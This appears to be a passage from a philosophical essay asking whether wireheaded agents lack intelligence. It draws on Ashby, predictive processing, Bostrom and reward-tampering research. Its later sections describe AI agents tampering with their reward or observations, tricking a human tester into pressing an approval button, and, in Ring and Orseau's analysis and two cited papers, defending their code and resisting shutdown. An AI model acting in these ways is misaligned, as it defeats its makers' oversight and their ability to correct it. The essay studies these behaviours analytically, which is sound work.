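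Crosby and Shevlin contrast the bee with "Resilient Idiots" such as nematode worms, which also face little uncertainty, but only because their needs are simple and their surroundings stable. The expert is secure because it has put considerable resources into gaining knowledge. It would be odd if an agent became less intelligent by preparing so well that nothing could surprise it.

Crosby and Shevlin acknowledge that Wang's definition lets an intelligent agent have enough knowledge and resources for some easy tasks, but they think we can imagine an expert that has enough in every area of its life and is still intelligent.

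Thórisson's commentary gives a reason to doubt that such an expert could exist in the physical world. No two walks through a city are identical, and even an hour's walk involves too many interacting things for anyone to work out every combination in advance and store the right responses. An agent can be a complete expert only if its world is small or closed, and the bee is probably secure only in navigation.

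Even a bee that rarely faces uncertainty seems to have learned a good deal. Landmarks differ from hive to hive, so a bee can't inherit a list of them. If a beekeeper moved the hive, the bees would have to learn new ones. The bee is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an intelligent agent must often face uncertainty, but not to the claim that it must be able to adapt.

This distinction also helps with an agent that already knows its whole world. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a program to store the right reply to every position and never lose. An experienced human player never loses either, so the two look the same on the usual board, where neither has anything left to adapt to. On a board with four rows and four columns, the human works out a new way to play after a few games, while the program has no stored reply for any position and cannot create one.

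Unlike the program, the human had the power to adapt before anyone drew the larger board. Having nothing to adapt to is a fact about an agent's circumstances, so it doesn't by itself count against the agent's intelligence. Under the definition, only the program is unintelligent, and in Wang's terms it has just skill.

Some people will still find this verdict too harsh when the stored skill is very impressive. Thórisson argues that it fits ordinary usage better than it seems to. Researchers have often pursued some ability for years as AI, then called the resulting program "just an algorithm" once it became a normal part of computer science. On Wang's definition they were right to change their minds, because a conventional program runs a procedure that someone else worked out and cannot produce a new one. Their change of mind is weak evidence, since people may simply lose respect for whatever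 they understand, but it suggests that excluding stored skill takes the definition less far from ordinary usage than one might expect.

Researchers also disagree about whether the definition has to mention limited resources. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from its observations but has unlimited computing power. Wang objects that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter think that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". We don't need to settle this to judge a wireheaded agent, because real agents all have limited resources, and the capacity to succeed again after a change is the same whether or not the agent is short of time.

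Crosby and Shevlin's other type, the "Fragile Genius", resembles the rat more closely. They imagine a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably eat, get dressed or even obtain paper to write on without other people's help. They argue that most of us are fragile geniuses to some degree, because we would struggle to find food or build a shelter without our culture's technology and knowledge.

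The composer's difficulties mean that the composer's adaptability is limited in range, but not that it is absent. Writing a new symphony involves solving problems that nobody has a ready procedure for, so a composer who does it well is constantly adapting within music. City-dwellers in a forest would do badly at first, but many could learn with enough time or a teacher. Only an agent that could never learn anything new, in music or elsewhere, would lack the power to adapt, and it is hard to imagine that agent writing the symphonies.

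A rat that goes hungry while pressing a pedal to stimulate its brain produces nothing that shows intelligence, so any argument that it is intelligent has to rest on what it could still do away from the pedal.

### Changes that have not happened yet

Chen objects instead that the definition undervalues planning. We judge adaptation relative to an existing environment, so we tend to look at how an agent responds to present pressures. Someone who stores water months before a drought has acted intelligently, but there is no drought to adapt to yet.

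This objection to Wang is too strong. Wang describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations, so preparing for a drought because earlier summers were dry clearly counts. Planning also fits Thórisson's account, in which agents invent constraints for themselves. For example, a teacher who decides to finish marking before noon, to leave the afternoon free for writing a paper, makes the morning harder for the sake of something that hasn't happened yet.

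Chen's complaint does hold against a definition that requires an agent to succeed "again" after circumstances change. Suppose the electricity in a block of flats has failed on several Friday afternoons. One cleaning robot stops with a flat battery each time, and after a few weeks learns to finish its rounds by resuming where it stopped. Another notices the pattern and charges itself every Friday morning. The second robot handles the problem better, but a tester who measured only recovery would give it no credit, because it never fails after learning the pattern.

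The wording therefore needs to change slightly. An agent with the power to adapt can keep succeeding through a change, or succeed again after one. Staying successful is evidence of that power only if the agent responded to the change, because a robot with an enormous battery would also get through Friday without learning anything. Moving the power cuts to Tuesdays would distinguish the two robots. The one that learned the pattern should eventually start charging on Tuesday mornings, while the other would behave as before and get through only if its battery was large enough.

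### A definition or a sign

Chen's most general objection is that successful adaptation is "more the result of intelligence than its definition". We infer that an agent is intelligent from watching it adapt, much as we infer that someone is strong from watching them lift a heavy crate. Crosby and Shevlin similarly call adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources "highly indicative of intelligence".

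The objection seems correct if "adaptation" means what an agent actually does. It has less force against a definition in terms of capacity, because the capacity to adapt isn't a result of being able to adapt, just as strength isn't a result of being able to lift things.

Chen could fairly reply that citing a capacity explains very little. Saying that a crow solved a puzzle because it has the capacity to solve new puzzles is like saying a pill makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Chen also thinks the adaptive definition can't explain why imagining abstract things should count as intelligent. Chen proposes instead that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from those predictions, which explains at least something about how an intelligent agent does what it does.

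A definition can be useful without explaining the mechanism, though. We can define strength as the ability to exert force without explaining how muscles work. In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Xu (2024) treats intelligence roughly this way. Xu makes adaptation, or learning, an indispensable part of the definition and says that adaptation follows "certain principles", which researchers can describe from different perspectives. They can then agree about what an intelligent system does while disagreeing about how. But such a definition is less fruitful than one that includes a correct account of the mechanism, if anyone has one.

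Chen considers the adaptive definition very simple, and thinks it can be highly exact if testers apply it carefully. For example, they might train a person and a program to recognise faces in Japan, then test both on faces in Kenya or the Netherlands. The main threat to exactness is that "adapting" tends to mean gaining a survival advantage when we talk about animals, but handling a wider range of tasks when we talk about programs. Carnap found that "probability" covered two different concepts, and "adaptation" may too until someone fixes what counts as success.

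Chen also doubts that anyone can fully test the power to adapt, since there is no complete list of environments. The same is true of nearly every general ability. A driving examiner sees a candidate on a few roads for less than an hour, but we don't conclude that driving ability is undefined.

These tests best support defining intelligence as an individual agent's capacity to use its own experience to change what it does, so that it keeps succeeding or succeeds again across a range of new circumstances. This definition excludes viruses and stored tables but includes the bee, the composer and the person who prepares for a drought. Borderline cases, such as the immune system, would score very low for range. Premise 1 of the wireheading argument is reasonable if it uses this definition.

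Premise 2 concerns how well a wireheaded agent adapts in practice, which is only a sign of its capacity to adapt. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a *maximal* capacity because people who do well on formal tests don't always use their ability in daily life. They report a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and typical intellectual engagement. So even in people who aren't wireheaded, ordinary behaviour is a moderate guide to what they could do at their best.

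## Choosing the standard of success

To judge premise 2, that a wireheaded agent adapts poorly to its environment, we need a standard of success. The standard could be that the agent survives or reproduces, that it gets what it wants, that its reward signal is high, or that it does a task someone else has set. A healthy wild rat usually meets the first three together, because eating keeps it alive, satisfies its hunger and feels rewarding. A wireheaded rat can meet some of these three standards while failing others.

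### Staying alive

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a brain that works like a machine can produce adaptive behaviour. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) first rejected the idea that an animal behaves adaptively if it responds "correctly" to a stimulus, because he thought "correctly" could only mean doing what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

Ashby's own definition relies on what he called essential variables, which are quantities so closely linked to survival, and to each other, that a large change in one soon upsets the rest. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will quickly kill him. Ashby counts behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within the limits the body can stand. A kitten that walks into a fire is not yet behaving adaptively,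 but an older cat is when it moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, because this keeps its skin temperature within limits.

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to show how a system could reach this kind of stability by itself. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' distances from their central positions represented variables such as blood pressure or skin temperature. Each unit sent the others a current that depended on how far its own magnet had moved, which moved their magnets in turn. With some settings, the disturbance from a knock to one magnet soon died away, but with others it grew until the magnets swung to their extremes.

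A rotary switch in each unit controlled the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Each switch had 25 positions, with values Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four together gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine recovered from a disturbance like this:

1. A magnet starts to swing away from the centre instead of returning.
2. At about 45 degrees it closes a relay, and the unit's switch moves to its next position, which changes the currents.
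3. If the magnet stays beyond the limit, the switch keeps moving.
4. Once a setting brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

In one trial Ashby reversed a connection in one unit, so that a current that had pushed the magnet back now pushed it away. The first new setting happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another trial he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, then stabilized with new settings that worked with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed the fibre.

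The homeostat isn't very intelligent, since it tries settings at random and learns nothing about why one works. But it gives "succeeds again after circumstances change" an exact meaning: the magnets return to within their limits and stay there.

### The variable and its gauge

An animal can't observe most of its essential variables directly. It relies on signals such as thirst and pain, which can be wrong. Ashby mentions dogs with an opening in the gullet, so that the water they drank never reached the stomach. After some hours without water, they drank about as much as they lacked and then stopped, although their bodies were as short of water as before.

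Ashby also uses a numerical example to explain how changing the gauge can change a system's goal. Suppose a system like the homeostat changes its settings whenever its own variables leave the range from 0 to 10. An outside quantity *a* affects the system through a gauge that reads 5*a* − 20. The system will end up keeping *a* between 4 and 6, because the gauge reads 0 at 4 and 10 at 6. If someone alters the gauge to read 5*a* + 5, the same system will keep *a* between −1 and 1.

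A wire is like a device that always reports 5, whatever the value of *a*. The reading never leaves the permitted range, so the switches never move again, and *a* can drift anywhere. If *a* is the amount of water in a rat's blood, the system looks stable while the rat is dying. Wireheading fails by the survival standard because the agent keeps the gauge's reading within limits instead of the variable itself.

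The same movement can therefore be adaptive in one box and not in another. Ashby describes an experiment by O. H. Mowrer in which a rat got shocks from a metal floor until it pressed a pedal. After about ten trials, the rat usually went straight to the pedal. Pressing it stopped a current that might have injured the rat, whereas pressing the pedal in Olds's box only produced a signal. Numbing the paws of Mowrer's rat would also have stopped the pain, but the current could still have injured it.

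A considerable advantage of this standard is that an observer can apply it without knowing what an animal wants. But it doesn't rule out every wireheaded agent. A cleaning robot that writes points into its own memory, but still drives to its charger whenever its battery runs low, is keeping its charge, its most obvious essential variable, within limits. For software, it may be unclear what has to survive. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a program that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

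Survival is also a doubtful standard for human intelligence. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He admitted the question was hard and said he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides that restate Ashby's account, requires only that behaviour *contribute* to keeping the essential variables within limits. This standard is fairer to an animal that does everything it can against an overwhelming infection, but someone who knowingly goes on hunger strike still fails it.

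### Leaving descendants

Biologists often judge adaptation by reproduction, which can conflict with survival, as when a parent starves to feed its young. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why organisms rarely wirehead, calls wireheading "evolutionarily maladaptive". Reward signals evolved because they made animals do things that helped them reproduce. An animal that can fake the signals spends its time faking them. For example, a drug addict who cares more about the next dose than about food or sex is less likely to reproduce.

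Tomasik expects that if a drug is common enough in a species' surroundings, evolution will favour individuals that don't find it very rewarding. This may partly explain why wireheading seems rare in nature. Such selection doesn't protect rats from an electrode, since their ancestors never encountered one.

The argument supports premise 2 well if "adapts poorly" means "leaves fewer descendants". But in that sense anyone who uses birth control adapts poorly too, and Tomasik lists sex with birth control, junk food and video games as mild forms of wireheading. Few people would conclude that a couple who decide not to have children are unintelligent. Tomasik, who doesn't care about spreading genes for their own sake, would presumably agree. The evolutionary argument explains why natural selection tends to remove a taste for false reward, but having that taste doesn't mean that an agent lacks ability.

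### Getting what the agent wants

Legg and Hutter's definition mentions achieving goals, and Sternberg's earlier one was about getting what one wants in life. Both suggest judging an agent by its own goal. The best reason for this is fairness. In the marshmallow experiment, children could have some marshmallows at once or wait and get more, and people tend to regard waiting as the more intelligent choice. Chen points out that a child who dislikes marshmallows would be an outlier. If that child doesn't wait, the reason is the child's tastes, and we can't infer anything about the child's ability to plan.

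For a wireheaded agent, we also have to decide whether to use the goal it had before the wire or the one it has now. Tomasik illustrates the difference with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an "experience machine". In Tomasik's version, the machine makes its user believe that the user, the user's family and the whole world are perfectly happy. Most people wouldn't want to use it. Tomasik's explanation is that they care about more than their own happiness, and he writes a parent's goal as a sum something like this:

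utility = own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose a parent has two children and counts each child's happiness at half the weight of their own. The parent's happiness is 6 out of 10 and each child's is 8, so the total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. In the machine, the parent's happiness would rise to 10, but the neglected children's would fall to 2 each, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The parent would believe that everyone was at 10 and that the total was 20. A parent who judges the machine by what would really happen will refuse it, because 12 is less than 14, but an agent that cares only about the total it will later believe in will accept it.

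If someone puts the parent in the machine by force, the parent still has the same goal but is failing at it without knowing. If the machine also replaced the parent's love of the children with a desire to stay connected, the parent would be failing at the old goal but succeeding at the new one. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. So an agent that could foresee what a wire would do to its goals, and connected itself anyway, may well have made a mistake then, but it doesn't follow that it is making mistakes now.

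The standard becomes useless if we treat whatever an agent does as its goal, because then every agent always succeeds. Ashby quotes an observation by the psychologist William McDougall that helps avoid this. A guinea pig taken from its hole will run back, and will try to get round any obstacle in the way. On this view, a goal is something the agent returns to by different routes. A rat that climbs a barrier to reach the pedal probably wants the current. If it gives up at the first obstacle, its pressing may be little more than a habit.

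### Keeping the reward signal high

Chen discusses defining intelligence as the ability to maximise reward, an idea he connects with 2021 work by David Silver and colleagues. This definition is simple, and it is easy to apply to many programs because their reward is a number one can look up. By this standard, a wireheaded agent seems to be doing as well as any agent could.

Even so, the rat that presses until it collapses does not succeed in the long run. Suppose a rat gets 1,000 bursts of current for each hour on the pedal. If it presses day and night and dies after four days, it gets 96,000. A rat that presses for twelve hours a day, and spends the rest eating, drinking and sleeping, gets 360,000 in a month. The starving rat does well only over a short period, like a child who takes the marshmallows at once. Chen thinks that judging reward moment by moment overrates greedy agents, but that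 if we judge only the final total, we can't tell foresight from luck.

Chen also compares a state of very high reward to a "dark room", because an agent that finds such a state will try to stay in it. The comparison comes from a dispute about the brain.

### The dark room

In predictive processing theories, the brain's basic aim is to minimise the difference between what it predicts and what it senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's "free-energy principle" is the best-known version. Free energy here is a quantity that is never smaller than surprise, so keeping it low keeps surprise low. Critics object that animals should then look for a dark, silent room and stay in it, because nothing surprising happens there.

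Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. In information theory, the surprise of an observation *s* for an agent with a model *m* of its world is

surprise = −log₂ *p*(*s* | *m*)

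where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the observation. If a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to an hour of complete darkness and silence, that hour carries about 6.6 bits of surprise. An ordinary noisy hour with a probability of 0.5 carries only 1 bit. The person will therefore leave the room, even though the signals inside it hardly vary. For a cave animal that gives the dark hour a probability of 0.9, the surprise is about 0.15 bits, and it will stay. Friston adds that such animals do exist.

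The agent can also have expectations about its own body. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives the example of an inborn aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. In the theory, this aversion is a belief that these states are improbable. The idea is close to Ashby's essential variables, but the limits are now part of the agent's model.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that the reply explains why the agent leaves the room but worry that it explains too much. If we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't stay in them, we could explain dancing or giving to charity in the same way, and no behaviour would count against the theory. They also point out that an agent that predicts "I am drinking" but has a dry mouth can remove the mismatch either by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark,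 in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions about the body have high "precision" from birth, meaning roughly that the brain gives them a lot of weight. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that an agent that minimises its errors over the long term will explore, and so will leave the room.

As with wireheading, the agent is supposed to optimise one quantity inside itself, and there seems to be an easy way to do it. The parallel isn't exact, because the theory has no reward signals, desires or drives, as Klein (2020) notes in *Predictive Processing*.

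Part of Friston's reply does apply to wireheading. The reward an agent gets from a tenth hour of pressing a pedal depends on the agent, just as surprise does. Tomasik suggests that evolution gave animals boredom and diminishing returns because a learner without them might exploit a single source of reward until it died of thirst. An agent that gets bored would leave the pedal, much as a human leaves the dark room.

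The reply is much weaker against a wire that bypasses these safeguards. A person in a dark room still gets thirsty, and the thirst is an unexpected signal that gets stronger. A sufficiently good delusion box would supply all the signals of a well-fed animal having a normal day, so the agent's surprise would stay low and nothing in its model would give it a reason to leave. Similarly, if a wire holds the reward signal at its maximum, boredom cannot lower it.

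Friston could still answer that such agents wouldn't last long. He remarks that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and says the tautology is deliberate. That seems right, but it judges the agent by whether it survives, which is Ashby's standard again. If we judge by the reward signal alone, an agent with its signal stuck at the maximum can't fail, whatever happens around it, so its perfect score is no evidence of a power to adapt. The standard becomes informative only when something threatens the signal, for instance when someone disconnects the pedal and the rat has to find another way to get the current.

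### Doing a task that someone else has set

For a machine, the most natural standard is often the job its makers built it to do. Chen's test of whether a program can handle a wider range of tasks applies this kind of standard, since people usually choose the tasks. By this standard, a cleaning robot that awards itself points fails because it leaves the floor dirty.

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the main objection to calling the robot unintelligent on those grounds. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If we gave it a different task and it went on counting, it would be strange to conclude that it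 couldn't have done the task.

Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, but he argues that the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore very intelligent. Someone might think that a rat is irrational to prefer electrical brain stimulation to water and still admit that it is clever about getting the stimulation. Someone who calls a wireheaded agent stupid for spending its life on something worthless is judging its goal rather than its ability.

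The thesis depends partly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, though, so someone who thinks intelligence includes the wisdom to choose worthwhile goals can reject it. Bostrom also allows that a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. Other agents may stop needing some of their intelligence. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A wireheaded agent might let its abilities decay similarly, but we can't tell from its choice of goal whether it has.

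The designer's standard measures a robot's usefulness, which can differ from its intelligence, just as a brilliant employee who refuses to work is useless to the firm but not stupid. There are still several good arguments for the standard. One is that a buyer who wants a clean floor needs to know whether the robot will clean it, whatever the robot's own goals are.

It is better for the tester to give the agent a reason to do the task. Ashby did this with the homeostat, despite his complaint about experimenters who decide what counts as correct. He made a rule that when he moved the first magnet, the second had to move the opposite way. Whenever it moved the same way, he pushed a third magnet past its limit, which made the switches change position. After two of these "punishments" the machine followed the rule. If an agent fails under such conditions, that is fair evidence that it can't do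 the task, because the task now affects something the agent already keeps within limits. Wireheading can break this connection, so the tester has to find something the wire doesn't already supply, or make the wire itself depend on the task.

The defender can also choose tasks that would help the agent achieve almost any goal. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals often have the same reasons to stay in existence, protect their goals and acquire resources. A wireheaded robot doesn't need a clean floor, but it does need electricity. If someone moves its charger and it can't find a new socket, it fails by both its maker's standard and its own.

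### Keeping to one standard

The same agent can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. The table shows this for the thirsty rat and two cleaning robots that recharge themselves on time. The first robot wants points and writes them into its memory. The second wants a clean floor, but a prankster has replaced its camera feed with a film of a clean floor.

| Agent | Survival | Its own goal | Reward signal | Task set by others |
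|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat that wants only the current and ignores its water | Fails | Succeeds until it collapses | Succeeds until it collapses | Fails, if the task is to find the water |
| Robot that writes its own points | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Robot watching the film | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

The argument works only if both premises use the same standard. A reader can easily accept premise 1 while thinking of people who are good at getting what they want, and premise 2 while thinking of a rat dying of thirst. "Adapt" then means different things in the two premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

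The agent's own goal seems the best standard of success for a definition of intelligence. It doesn't imply that hunger strikers, childless couples or disobedient employees are unintelligent, and it still lets an agent fail. By this standard, Premise 2 is false of the robot that writes its own points, at least while nothing threatens its supply, but true of the robot watching the film, which wants something it isn't getting. If the film is good enough, though, the second robot has no evidence that anything is wrong, and a very intelligent agent in its place would be fooled too.

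## Finding out how the agent is wireheaded and what it can still do

The robot that writes its own points and the robot watching a film of a clean floor both get high reward while their floors are dirty, but only the first can still see the dirt. We need to know what the shortcut has altered and what it has left working before we can decide what either robot could do about a change in its flat.

### Who made the change, and what it affected

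In Olds's experiments someone else supplied the reward, and the rat's eyes and ears worked as before. A robot that writes its own points controls its reward signal, but its camera still shows the flat as it is. If it instead plays a film in front of its camera, it falsifies its observations and loses its information about the flat. Someone might also rewrite an agent's goal, for instance from "clean the floor" to "stay connected". That agent may still see and reason perfectly well but use both abilities for the new goal.

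These cases can overlap. When a prankster swaps the camera feed, someone else is responsible and the observations are false. So it helps to ask separately who made the change and what it affected. Knowing who made the change helps in judging whether the agent has shown any ingenuity, but it helps little in judging what the agent can do now.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between a seized signal and false observations with a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its makers want it to gain a point for each diamond there and lose one for each rock. Two squares on the grid control these values, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. An agent that simply maximises reward will set both values to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike.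 It still sees the whole grid accurately and moves objects well.

In a second version, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with these pictures and walking to the goal area, but then it can no longer see any real rocks or diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose reward depends on its camera images has some reason not to tamper with the camera if it also needs those images to navigate. That reason disappears if the reward comes from a separate sensor. An agent with two sensors is therefore more likely to tamper, but tampering impairs it less, because it can corrupt the reward sensor and still see through the camera.

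The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts exploits by where they happen, and puts reward tampering, rewritten software tests and camera-angle tricks together at the level of the environment. This helps developers decide what to secure, but it doesn't separate agents that have cut off their own information about the world from agents that still receive it.

### Whether wireheading is a natural category

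Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, doubts that "wireheading" refers to a definite kind of behaviour. He imagines an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button to confirm that it is behaving well. The AI tricks the tester into pressing the button. If its makers wanted an honest test, this looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the makers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same software using the same trick has done exactly what they wanted. Armstrong concludes that an agent can wirehead only relative to some desired goal.

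Armstrong has also attempted to define wireheading for AI. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards an implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure progress towards that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured.

Suppose an AI's task is to raise the air pressure over the whole Earth. It wireheads if it edits its own reward counter, or if it builds a small sealed dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the entire atmosphere with carbon dioxide is probably not wireheading, though it may be a disaster, because it changes the atmosphere and not just the instruments. Building one dome around the planet and raising the pressure inside would not be wireheading either. The small domes could grow until they merged into the large one, so some cases in between must be borderline.

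The definition fits the usual examples, and the borderline cases are a minor problem. But the inspector example matters for premise 2. Fooling the inspector takes the same knowledge of people whether or not the makers approve, so we can't conclude that an agent adapts poorly just because it is labelled "wireheaded". We apply that label by comparing the agent's behaviour with somebody's purpose. Whether the camera shows the flat or a film, however, is a physical fact about the agent that affects what it can do.

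### The delusion box

The best-known formal treatment is by Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents are variations on AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power. At each step an "inner" environment, which stands for the real world, produces an observation. This passes through the delusion box before it reaches the agent:

observation received = *d*(observation from the inner environment)

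Here *d* is a small program that the agent chooses. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box. The initial program passes everything through unchanged, so the agent sees the world as it is until it chooses a different program.

Ring and Orseau ask what four kinds of agent would do with the box. The agents learn and plan in the same way, and differ in what they count as success and how far ahead they look:

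- The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as one part of each observation, and maximises the total over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeker succeeds once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of getting there.
- The prediction-seeker scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some future time.

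The reward-seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1. At first, however, it doesn't know whether there is a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Its expected reward per step is then

using the box: at least *P* × 1

not using it: at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1

The first line counts nothing for the possibility that the box doesn't exist. The second assumes that, without a box in the world, honest work would earn a perfect reward. Both assumptions favour honest work, so if the first line still comes out higher, the agent will certainly use the box. That happens when

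*P* > *P* × *r* + 1 − *P*

*P* × (2 − *r*) > 1

*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that averages 0.6 without the box will use it once *P* exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At *P* = 0.75, the box is worth at least 0.75 and honest work at most 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.70. An agent that averages 0.9 has less to gain from the box, so the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

The agent will switch at the threshold at the latest, and could easily switch earlier. If the first agent expected honest work to earn 0.6 whether or not a box existed, it would switch as soon as *P* passed 0.6. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to make *P* as high as the argument requires, so any agent that averages less than 1 from honest work ends up using the box.

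The agent has discovered an unusual feature of its environment, estimated its value and acted on that estimate, all without making a mistake. By its own standard, it has adapted very well up to this point. Whether premise 2 holds depends on what happens to the agent afterwards.

### Which agents blind themselves

The reward-seeker has to falsify only one number, its reward. Because the reward is a separate part of the observation, the box can set it to 1 and let everything else through. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but note that the agent can still reason as well as before and still finds out what is happening around it. If someone moves the furniture, a reward-seeking robot still sees the change but has no reason to care about it.

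The goal-seeker has no separate reward to falsify. It judges from its observations whether it has reached the goal, so it has to replace them with a sequence that looks like success. It also needs much less confidence than the reward-seeker. If the real goal takes *l* steps and the shortest convincing fake takes *k*, it will use the box once

*P* > 2^(*k* − *l*)

Suppose a robot needs ten steps to clean a room but could use a box to show itself a clean room in three. The robot is so impatient that a success seven steps sooner is worth 128 times as much to it. The threshold for trying the box is therefore a probability of 2⁻⁷, so the robot would try it even if it thought there was only about a 1% chance of having one.

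Critics of predictive processing worried about an agent that would stay in a dark room because nothing there would surprise it. The prediction-seeker is close to that agent, and a delusion box can serve as its dark room. Once it thinks it more likely than not that it has a box, it programs the box to show it something perfectly predictable. It takes fewer errors to learn that some box exists than to learn exactly which world it is in. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ *p* errors before it settles on a hypothesis with initial probability *p*. If all the worlds with boxes together had a probability of 1/8, the agent would need about three errors to become confident of being in one of them. If the particular world it is in had a probability of 1/1,024, it would need about ten to identify it. The agent can therefore start using the box well before it knows which world it is in.

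Only the knowledge-seeker avoids constant use of the box. An agent that writes its own observations can't be surprised by them, and an observation it fully expected rules out nothing. It could learn at most that it has a box. To find out what the inner environment is like, it has to let that environment's observations through. Ring and Orseau say only that it will not use the box "consistently", and it might well try the box briefly to see how it works.

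Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general intelligence. That conclusion may be premature, because an agent that only wants to learn might be no more willing to clean a floor than one that only wants points. The contrast between the other three agents is more useful for judging wireheads. The wireheaded reward-seeker still has everything it needs to respond to a change, while the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker don't notice the change. In one sense they are still able to notice it, since they could reprogram the box and look outside, but nothing they observe will ever give them a reason to.

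### When the agent can be destroyed

So far, nothing has threatened the agents. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's own code inside the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. They compare the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 if it isn't.

Their argument goes as follows:

1. As long as its code is intact, the best reward-seeker programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step.
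2. If something overwrites its code, a "simpleton" takes its place, which always does the same thing and sets the box to give 0.
3. So the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is intact.
4. That is also the survival agent's score, and the two agents look equally far ahead, so they behave in the same way.

Suppose the reward-seeker plans over 100 steps and expects somebody to overwrite it at step 40. It would collect 40 points if that happened, and could collect 100 by preventing it. Defending itself doesn't reduce its reward, because the box supplies the reward and leaves the other half of every action free. To survive, the agent has to notice threats, work out where they come from and respond when they change. By the standard of survival, it may adapt better than it did before it found the box, when it also had to clean the floor.

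This is probably the strongest formal reason to doubt premise 2, but it depends on special assumptions. The agent's code can change only into the simpleton's. The part of the observation that the agent leaves alone has to contain the true reward, so that the agent loses no information by falsifying the other part. The agent is also optimal, already knows exactly how its environment works, and has code that runs on an infinitely fast computer outside that environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it. They present most of their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs.

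Another of their results suggests that a survivor's adaptability could be quite narrow. In one imagined environment, action 1 is safe and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step. A survival agent that considers this environment likely enough will stop trying action 0 for good. If the danger later disappears, the agent will never find out, because it could only learn this by taking action 0. So it may respond well to new threats but miss new opportunities, and it might fail a test that rewards retrying an action after conditions improve.

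The agents that blind themselves are worse off. A goal-seeker that might be destroyed has to choose between watching for danger and looking at its false success. Ring and Orseau think it may first seek a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it needs information to survive, but any real information risks a prediction error. Either agent could be very capable until it blinds itself, and then be destroyed by a threat that a much simpler animal would have seen.

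Two papers reach similar conclusions about reward-seekers without using a delusion box. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent maximising all its future reward must prevent anyone from turning off its computer or ending its tampering, so even the possibility of tampering later would give it a reason to preserve itself now. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a short proof about an agent with a "rewire" action, which fixes every future reward above anything the agent could earn legitimately. The best policy is to take that action and, because the agent gets nothing after a shutdown, to resist shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than zero.

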